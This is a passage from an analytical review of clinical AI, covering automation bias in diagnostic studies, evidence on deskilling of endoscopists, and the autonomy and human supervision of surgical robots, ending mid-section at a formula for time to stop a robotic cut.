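Physicians went from right to wrong in 23 decisions, or 3% of the total. But the physician was right at first and the AI wrong in only 48 decisions. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17, or 35%. The 3% indicates how often patients might be harmed, while the 35% indicates how well physicians worked as a check on the AI. A better model would lower the 3% by making fewer mistakes, but might not change the 35%.

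The physicians also rejected good advice. In 171 decisions they were wrong at first and the AI was right. They adopted its answer in 110 of these and rejected it in 61, so they lost far more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Medical Economics describes a well-documented tendency for people, especially highly trained experts, to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. Telling these physicians to be more sceptical might have saved some of the 17 answers they lost to bad advice, but also lost some of the 110 they gained from good advice.

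In tasks where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves someone:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI says 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate (a weight of 0.5). Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice, and a study of cancer risk in which GPs moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. In their own experiment, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's first estimate. Splitting the difference is sensible when two estimates are independent and about equally good, because their errors partly cancel. But if the pathologist's estimate is good and the AI's is bad, splitting the difference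 makes the final estimate worse than her first one.

Clinicians and AI can also make the same mistake without either influencing the other. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses in some consultations, and ran in the background with its suggestions hidden in the others. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them 74.6% of the time when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% when they couldn't.

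When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of cases. Doctors who could not see it still gave that diagnosis in 38.8% of cases. Without this second group, the whole 55.8% would have looked like automation bias. Seeing the suggestion may explain the 17-point difference, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors could not look anything up, and the research team included the assistant's maker. Even so, doctors who have never seen the AI's answer can make the same mistake, so they are not a fully independent check on it.

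### Training in AI

If clinicians follow bad advice because they don't understand the tools, training should help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models. The training covered what the models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

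*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the participants chose to use ChatGPT, which was optional. Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases.

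Those averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the 14-point gap in first-choice diagnoses came entirely from the three with errors, where the gap would have been about 29 points. The physicians also had favourable conditions for checking, with more than 12 minutes per case and access to their usual reference sources.

In the trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from the machine's errors, and a hospital that relies on a shorter online course has even less reason for confidence. The training may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

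Medical expertise may protect clinicians from AI errors more than knowledge of AI does. In the mammography, aneurysm and resident studies, more experienced readers were better at resisting wrong suggestions, and the more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI. Experience can't be randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Expertise is still a plausible explanation, because clinicians usually need some idea of the correct answer to recognize an error.

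### Whether explanations help

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians catch more errors when the AI explains itself. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

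| What the radiologists saw | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and the explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 80.0% (first on the list) |
| Step-by-step reasoning and a diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

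Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The last column of the table shows that radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning repeated its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only its answer. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format. But when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, they found no significant benefit. The figures for wrong diagnoses also rest on few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format.

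The list of five diagnoses did worst, although it is closest to the way doctors are taught to think. When both the first diagnosis on the list and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis as their own in 80% of cases. Perhaps they assumed that somebody had already considered the alternatives.

Citations that seem to support the AI's answer also make physicians more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether the AI's sources supported its answer. When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they thought none did. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no support for the AI's answer,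 but in only 8 of 23 if they saw support.

It is reasonable to trust an answer more when a source supports it. The AI was correct on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated the question thought a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. But a source can also seem to support a wrong answer, and it is then just as persuasive. The comparison may overstate how much the citations persuaded physicians, because those who were already partly convinced may have been more likely to see support in them.

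In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, and deferred most when a language model's explanation came first. The physicians in Chanda's study always answered before they saw the AI's answer, so they might have given up more than 17 of their 48 correct answers in a clinic where the AI's answer was already on the screen.

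Image-reading software may highlight the parts of a scan that supposedly led to its result, but many of these explanations are approximations that a separate method produces afterwards. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A radiologist could be convinced by a highlighted area that had little to do with why the software made its mistake. An explanation is more useful if the clinician can check it against something else, such as a blood result or the full text of the guideline.

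### How a tool can help and still weaken the check

Software can make readers worse at catching its own misses and still help them to find more cancers overall. The share of all cancers that readers detect with AI is

$$\text{detection} = s\,r_f + (1-s)\,r_u$$

Here *s* is the share of cancers the AI flags, *r_f* is the share of flagged cancers that readers catch, and *r_u* is the share of unflagged cancers they catch.

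Suppose the AI flags 90% of cancers, and readers catch 39% of the rest, as in the eye-tracking study. Suppose also that readers without AI would find 71% of all cancers, whether or not the AI would have flagged them. The AI then breaks even when

$$0.9\,r_f + 0.1 \times 0.39 = 0.71$$

which gives *r_f* = 0.746. Assistance helps as long as readers catch more than about 75% of the flagged cancers. If they catch 90%, the results for 1,000 cancers are as follows.

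| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers that the AI flags | 639 | 810 |
| 100 cancers that the AI misses | 71 | 39 |
| All 1,000 | 710 | 849 |

Readers find 139 more cancers with AI, so a hospital would be right to call the software a success. But a hospital that counted only the total would not see that readers have become a much weaker check on the software. Of the 100 cancers the software misses, readers now also miss 61, compared with 29 before.

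The assumption that unaided readers find 71% of both flagged and unflagged cancers is probably wrong, because the cancers that software flags are likely to be easier for people to find too. The required gain can be calculated without that assumption. If the AI flags a share *s* of cancers and lowers readers' detection of the rest by *d*, it must raise their detection of flagged cancers by at least *d*(1 − *s*)/*s* to avoid lowering detection overall. With *d* at 32 points and *s* at 90%, the required gain is 3.6 points. In the eye-tracking test set, the AI flagged only 26 of 40 cancers (65%), so the same 32-point drop would require a gain of about 17 points.

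The net effect of AI on breast screening looks positive. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that AI made them better on average at telling the two groups apart. AI also helped them focus more on suspicious areas (RSNA, 2025). In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it.

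This benefit depends on the software continuing to flag most cancers. In the example above, if *s* fell below about 63%, readers would do worse with the AI than without it. Clauser warns that updating the mammography machine or the AI can change how well the AI performs, and that even experienced radiologists who are used to good results might overlook the change.

Clinicians have missed a failure on this scale before. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers then tested it on records of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. As with the spending algorithm, clinicians could not easily see the problem by looking at one patient at a time.

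### What the experiments leave out

These experiments don't directly show how often harm occurs in real hospitals. The software was wrong far more often than a clinical product should be, in 12 of 40 cases in the mammography experiment and 28 of 60 in the eye-tracking study. Such frequent errors could have taught some participants to distrust the software, so clinicians who use a more reliable tool might be less alert. But the researchers often chose difficult cases, on which anyone would be more inclined to take advice.

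The participants also knew that no patient would suffer if they made a mistake. They might take more care with a real patient, or less at the end of a long shift. Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by limiting the time for half of the images. Wrong advice did not overturn correct judgements more often under the time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

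The groups were small, and the language models are old by 2026 standards. Newer models should make fewer mistakes on cases like these, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. None of the experiments followed clinicians through months of ordinary work, when they would learn where a particular tool tends to go wrong.

Radiologists would be slow to learn about the cancers their software misses. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, of which 30 show cancer, and her software flags 27 of these. If she becomes 32 percentage points less likely to spot the three it doesn't flag, she will miss about one more cancer a year. She would probably find out only if the cancer was diagnosed later and somebody went back to the old mammogram.

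## Whether clinicians lose skills or never acquire them

Clinicians who work with AI for months or years may become worse at doing the same task without it. In a 2026 survey of American health workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, according to Nature's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The most direct evidence on whether this happens comes from colonoscopy, because hospitals already record how often each doctor finds something.

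In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps (growths on the bowel wall). Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. Detection software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

### How a tool can weaken a skill or teach it

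An endoscopist who relies on the software may lose her skill at finding polyps (deskilling), and a trainee may never gain it (never-skilling). But finding fewer polyps without the software can also reflect a harmless change in what doctors practise. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". If software reliably points out polyps, the endoscopist may spend less time scanning each frame and more time exposing parts of the bowel that the camera would otherwise miss. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities people need when the software is off or wrong.

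The software could weaken an endoscopist's skill by giving her less practice. If the box appears before she has noticed the polyp, she loses a chance to find it herself and never learns whether she would have. She may also search less. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. In a letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov take this to mean that endoscopists wait for boxes instead of searching systematically.

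An endoscopist gets little feedback without software. If she overlooks a polyp, it stays in the bowel and usually nobody tells her. Software that marks the polyp shows her what she missed and where, so she could learn to look more carefully at similar folds of the bowel wall.

Experiments outside medicine suggest that the form of AI help affects how much people learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Students with unrestricted AI did better during practice than students who never had it, but did worse than them once the AI was removed. An AI tutor that gave more structured help largely avoided this harm. Similarly, an endoscopist might learn more from software that showed its findings only after she had examined a stretch of bowel, because she would make her own attempt before seeing a correction.

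### A fall in detection in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the study that the two letters discuss, is the most often cited evidence for deskilling. Four Polish centres began using detection software in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the endoscopists kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

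The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six points with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. Patients whose endoscopists have higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so a drop of this size would matter if it is real.

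However, the patients also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those done without it. The later patients were slightly younger, and endoscopists found adenomas in only 14.8% of patients under 60, compared with 35.6% of older ones. But more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, and that should have raised the detection rate.

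After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were still 31% lower, an odds ratio of 0.69. But the adjustment used only two age groups, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in 37% of cases. If people from the waiting list had milder complaints, the adjustment would not have accounted for that.

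The results with the software switched on are another reason for doubt. The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% a few months earlier without the software, although this difference could be due to chance. In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the rate from 28.4% to about 34%.

Either the endoscopists had become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation seems at least as likely. If it is right, nobody lost any skill, and the rise in the detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3% on days with the software is an ordinary, modest benefit.

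Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it had already weakened the skills of endoscopists in the unassisted groups. Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, finds this hard to support without knowing whether those endoscopists had used AI before each trial. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), she also points out that the Polish study did not record how long the endoscopists spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

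*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays a weaker objection from some critics, that two other measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the endoscopists had lost skill. But adenomas per colonoscopy dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. This fall of about 20% was nearly the same proportion as the fall in the main measure, and it only just missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but the uncertainty was about 0.03 either way, so the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

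When the researchers split the results by the endoscopists' sex, the five women accounted for more than 60% of the overall fall, though they did only about a quarter of the unassisted procedures. Their rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. The women's larger fall may have had nothing to do with their sex. They started with an unusually high rate, and an unusually high rate over three months is often followed by a more ordinary one.

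The speed of the change also makes a true loss of ability less likely. The endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of people this experienced would not change much in a few months, and use this to dismiss the idea that performance drifted for unrelated reasons. The same argument counts against deskilling. A lapse of attention on days without the boxes is more plausible, and the researchers suggest that the endoscopists may have become less focused. Such a lapse would be closer to complacency and might pass quickly, but the endoscopists would still miss adenomas on those days that should have been removed.

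### No clear change in Norway

A Norwegian trial tested how endoscopists perform when AI is taken away after they have used it (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

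| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The inexperienced endoscopists, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found more polyps while using the software, but the experienced ones did not. After they stopped using it, neither group differed significantly from where it started, with odds ratios of 1.03 for the inexperienced group and 0.93 for the experienced group, where 1 means no change.

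In the table, the inexperienced group's detection rate without AI rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this is weak evidence of learning because almost all of the rise comes from a change in which endoscopists did the colonoscopies. The three of the seven with the lowest initial rates did only 17, 25 and 14 colonoscopies in the last phase. If every endoscopist in the group had kept her original rate, the group would have found polyps in about 170 of the last 476 colonoscopies, and it found them in 173. By the same calculation, the experienced group would have found them in about 303 but found them in 284, a shortfall small enough to be chance.

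Pedersen and colleagues also classify individual endoscopists, counting six who "deskilled" and five who "upskilled". These labels mean little because, with 100 colonoscopies in each phase and a detection rate around 30%, chance alone could easily move an endoscopist's rate up or down by 12 percentage points.

The trial had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. The inexperienced endoscopists might have been expected to improve during the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases, so a flat result could mean that the software kept them from learning. One study gives some reason to doubt this, because trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies.

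### What the two studies rule out

The Polish and Norwegian results look contradictory, but the studies measured different things.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| When endoscopists worked without AI | On days when it was off, while they still used it on other days | After the clinics had removed it |
| What counted | Any adenoma | Any polyp the endoscopist judged to be at least 5 mm |
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 13, seven of them inexperienced |
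| Patients with inflammatory bowel disease | Excluded | Included (13% of patients) |
| Odds ratio, with its 95% confidence interval | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76–1.12); inexperienced 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

When the confidence intervals are converted to detection rates, the Polish interval runs from about 17% to 26%, all below the starting rate of 28.4%. The Norwegian interval for experienced endoscopists runs from about 23% to 31%, compared with a starting rate of 28.3%. For inexperienced endoscopists, it runs from 27% to 39%, compared with a starting rate of 31.9%.

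The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the six points found in the Polish study, but a loss of about five is still possible. The Polish study is evidence of some loss, though it could be as small as two or three points. A loss of about four points would fit both. These intervals account only for chance, not for any change in the patients.

Both results could also be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may last only while endoscopists still use AI on other days. If so, the Polish figure is the better guide for a hospital whose software fails for an afternoon, and the Norwegian figure is the better guide for a hospital that stops using it.

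The Norwegian trial might also have missed a loss of skill confined to small growths, because it excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. AI helps most with small adenomas. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mainly by helping endoscopists find adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also gained nothing from their software, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, which would have given them little chance to become dependent on it.

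According to Pedersen and colleagues, a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists for three years and found that their unassisted detection did not decline after the software arrived. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the weaker ones did not change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal", but endoscopists can improve over three years for many reasons besides the software.

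To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign endoscopists to periods with and without AI, then test them unassisted on similar patients. Budzyń and colleagues call for such trials. Each would need roughly 3,400 unassisted colonoscopies per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%. That is more than three times as many as the experienced Norwegians did in each phase.

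### Trainees who learn with AI

The closest thing to a direct test of never-skilling in colonoscopy provides evidence against it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The study examined the first 1,000 that each then did alone, without AI.

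Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile polyps (12.5% compared with 7.1%), which lie flat and are harder to see. They took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though this time was missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think they learned to look more thoroughly because the AI alerted them often.

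The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors. The researchers cite a study in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points even if they had trained with the same method. The published margin of error, from 2.9 to 7.6 points, doesn't account for differences between doctors because it treats the patients as independent. The trainees also weren't randomly assigned to the two methods.

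Small studies in radiology also suggest that AI can help trainees learn. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a randomised study of 12 residents learning to grade breast ultrasound scans. Those who learned with software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. Such software could be useful where no expert has time to teach.

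*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) reports a pilot study of junior radiologists learning to detect cleft lips and palates on scans of unborn babies. Over four rounds of exams on the same 200 cases, one group trained with AI detected 68–72% of the clefts, compared with 55–63% for a group trained without it. These results are evidence of learning only if the trainees took the exams unaided. They may have used the software during the exams, because the researchers describe the better results as coming "with the assistance of" it.

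Experiments that found harm mostly used general tools that supply answers, and mostly took place outside medicine. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 305 people worked through a series of problems. Those who had AI for the first 12 solved more of them than those who didn't. On the last three, which everyone did without AI, they solved fewer and skipped more. More people seem to have dropped out of the group that never had AI, so those who stayed may have been more able, which would exaggerate the gap. The skipping is still worrying for medicine, because difficult diagnoses take persistence.

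Another experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), used logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. A more useful result is that people's scores with AI overstated how well they later did without it. A medical school that examined students only with AI available could pass some who would struggle without it.

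### Forgetting a skill and never having it

Many educators think never-skilling, in which trainees never acquire a skill, is a greater danger than deskilling, in which clinicians lose one. Bajaj and Sakran, in *What happens when medical students rely on AI*, argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason can recover the ability, while one who never learned may not. *AI as Teammate* (2026) makes a similar point, describing deskilling as the easiest kind of harm to see and, in principle, to repair. A clinician who loses a skill scores lower than she used to and can go back to practising, whereas a trainee who never learned it has no earlier scores to compare against.

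A doctor who is out of practice may also still sense that a diagnosis doesn't fit and look it up, whereas someone who never learned to diagnose may have nothing to prompt the doubt. The mammography experiments support this, since the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions. Today's trainees may never gain the experience that protected their older colleagues. Surgery has the same problem if trainees watch a robot do the operations they need to practise.

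*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* reports interviews with clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation", especially juniors who had never worked without the software. Others thought the software could teach juniors to read ECGs by highlighting the important part of the trace.

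*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that trainees should perhaps not use AI in patient care until they have basic competence. But in Norway, only the inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first. Keeping AI from beginners might make them better doctors later but could mean worse care for the patients they treat now. A trainee could avoid some of this harm by examining the bowel herself first and then letting the software check, though this would make the procedure longer.

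*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* proposes that medical schools spend less time on memorising which symptoms indicate which diseases and more on how diseases work in the body. AI is already good at matching symptoms to diseases, and students who understand how diseases work could judge whether its diagnosis makes physical sense. This seems sensible, but it assumes that people can learn to judge a diagnosis without having made many themselves.

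The main reply to the educators is that medicine has given up skills before. Doctors once tasted urine to detect diabetes, and patients are no worse off because they stopped. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI to calculators and autopilot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the few small studies of deskilling by AI with a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

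How much a lost skill matters depends partly on how often people need it. Suppose AI raises detection by *G* points when it is on, and using it lowers detection by *L* points when it is off. The hospital then finds fewer adenomas overall only if the AI is off for more than this share of colonoscopies:

$$\frac{G}{G+L}$$

Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of eight points. If the Polish loss of six points were real, AI would do net harm only if it were off for more than 57% of colonoscopies. A hospital that used AI for nearly all colonoscopies should therefore accept the loss. But at Zhou's own hospital there was no clear gain, as the rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it. Without a gain to offset it, any loss of skill would leave patients worse off.

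The comparison with calculators works well for tasks like arithmetic, where the machine is almost never wrong. It is weaker for knowing what a reasonable answer looks like. At UCSF in 2013, the software multiplied correctly, but somebody needed to recognise that 38½ tablets was an absurd dose for the boy. A hospital can let its staff forget how to do a calculation as long as somebody can still recognise a wrong result or a separate system can catch it. Doctors could stop tasting urine because one laboratory test can be checked with another, but when detection software misses a polyp, the endoscopist is usually the only other check.

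## Who controls a surgical robot, and who can take over

When a surgical robot makes a wrong cut, the surgeon has to notice it, stop the machine and perhaps finish the operation by hand, and she may have only seconds to start. By contrast, an endoscopist whose software misses a polyp still holds the camera and can look again. How hard it is to recover from a surgical robot's error depends on how much the robot does by itself.

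### Levels of autonomy

Most surgical robots do not act on their own. The da Vinci, the main robot in chest surgery, moves its instruments only as the surgeon moves the controls at a console, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) grade robots on a five-level scale in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. They searched FDA records up to December 2023 and found 49 cleared surgical robots.

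| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2 | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3 | Also generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone in knee and hip surgery |
| 4 | Performs a whole procedure with minimal human help | 0 | |
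| 5 | Operates with no human involved | 0 | |

The count is almost three years old, so it leaves out newer products. Of the other two Level 3 robots, one plans prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. The thoracic review gives suturing as an example of a Level 3 task, but none of these three robots does it. Dental robots have reached Level 2, and some drill the jawbone by themselves under continuous supervision, according to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*.

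Surgeons disagree about autonomy levels. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4, and say pacemakers work at Level 5 "in all but name". The bone-milling robot does the same job on either scale, with the surgeon watching, so a hospital can learn little from a level number about who can catch a mistake.

It is more useful to ask who generates the options, who selects one, who carries it out and who monitors the result. These questions come from an international technical report on medical equipment, as described in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*. With a da Vinci, the surgeon does all four tasks. With TSolution One, software designs the procedure and the robot mills the bone, while the surgeon approves the plan and watches the cutting tool.

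Lee and colleagues found that with all cleared robots at Levels 2 and 3, the surgeon decides which automated actions go ahead. This approval is a safety check that depends on the surgeon's ability to recognise a bad plan. Bad plans are easier to recognise when the robot operates on bone, which keeps its shape during the operation, than on soft tissue, which stretches and shifts as the robot cuts it.

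### Research robots that work on soft tissue

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to do part of a gallbladder removal. The robot placed clips and made cuts on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, and succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

The robot uses two AI models. One analyzes the scene and produces an instruction in ordinary words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and the other turns the instruction into movement. According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), the team trained them on about 18,000 demonstrations with more than 30 other gallbladders. In some demonstrations, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then showed it how to recover. This training seems to have worked. In one video, the clip applier moves to clip two tubes at once, and the first model corrects it so that it clips only one.

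The trade site Electronics360 reported that the robot "could perform gallbladder surgery with 100% accuracy", which overstates the result. The robot did only the clipping and cutting, on organs with no circulation, and took longer than a human surgeon. Eight successes are also too few to establish reliability, because a robot that fails 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

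Stitching is harder. In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several AI models ten attempts each at stitching a practice pad. One model drove the needle through the wound all ten times and pulled the thread through nine times, but the needle went in an average of 3.2 millimetres from the target. When the researchers marked the target on the model's camera image, the average error fell to 1.3 millimetres, but the model drove the needle through only nine times and pulled the thread through seven times. After each failure, a person reset the equipment before the next step, whereas in a patient somebody would have to free the needle from living tissue.

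The most ambitious of these experiments concerns partial nephrectomy, an operation that removes a kidney tumour and leaves the rest of the kidney in place. The surgeon also removes a layer of healthy tissue around the tumour, called the margin, to avoid leaving cancer behind. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026), a robot removed eight tumours from model kidneys. The team based the models on scans of four patients and made them from hydrogel, a water-based material that conducts electricity and can be cut with an electric needle.

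One robot arm carries a camera and the cutting needle, and the other lifts the tumour with a vacuum cup. The camera shows only the surface of the kidney, so software trained on simulated operations estimates where the tumour and its margin lie underneath. The software then plans one cut, a human supervisor approves or rejects the plan, and the robot makes the cut. The robot photographs the kidney again before the software plans the next cut, because each cut changes the kidney's shape.

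None of the robot's 77 cuts went into a tumour. But a single bad cut can ruin an operation, so the 77 cuts are no stronger evidence about whole operations than the eight successes. With about ten cuts per tumour, a robot that makes 99% of its cuts correctly would still fail in roughly one operation in ten, if the errors are independent. Kilmer and colleagues cite a study in which 5.5% of operations on real patients left cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. To match that rate, the robot could make only about one bad cut in 170.

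A surgeon also removed one tumour from a model of each patient's kidney, using scissors for the deep cuts.

| Average per tumour | Robot (8 tumours) | Surgeon (4 tumours) |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the margin | 6.41 mm | 4.25 mm |
| Closest cut to the tumour | 2.17 mm | 0.57 mm |
| Kidney tissue removed | 11.6 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
| Time taken | 12 min 2 s | 3 min 46 s |

The surgeon also removed every tumour cleanly. The robot cut further from the tumour, but it removed more than twice as much kidney and took three times as long. Kilmer and colleagues had set it to leave a 6-millimetre margin, whereas the surgeon operated as they would on a real patient. A smaller margin would save more kidney but leave less room for error.

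People also intervened more than the word "autonomous" suggests. The supervisor asked for a new plan in six of the eight operations, 20 times in total and eight times in one operation. If each request replaced one plan, the supervisor rejected about a fifth of the plans (20 of 97). The vacuum cup also lost its grip three times, all on the same patient's model, and a person had to reattach it by hand.

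Kilmer and colleagues deliberately avoided SRT-H's approach, in which the robot makes mistakes and recovers from them. A robot can retry a missed grasp, but if it cuts into a tumour, nobody may know until the pathologist's report hours or days later, and cancer cells may already have spread. This is a good reason to check each cut before the robot makes it.

### Three seconds to stop a cut

The supervisor can also stop a cut that is already under way. The time available is the distance to the tumour, *m*, divided by the speed of the needle, *v*:

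$$t = \frac{m}{v}$$

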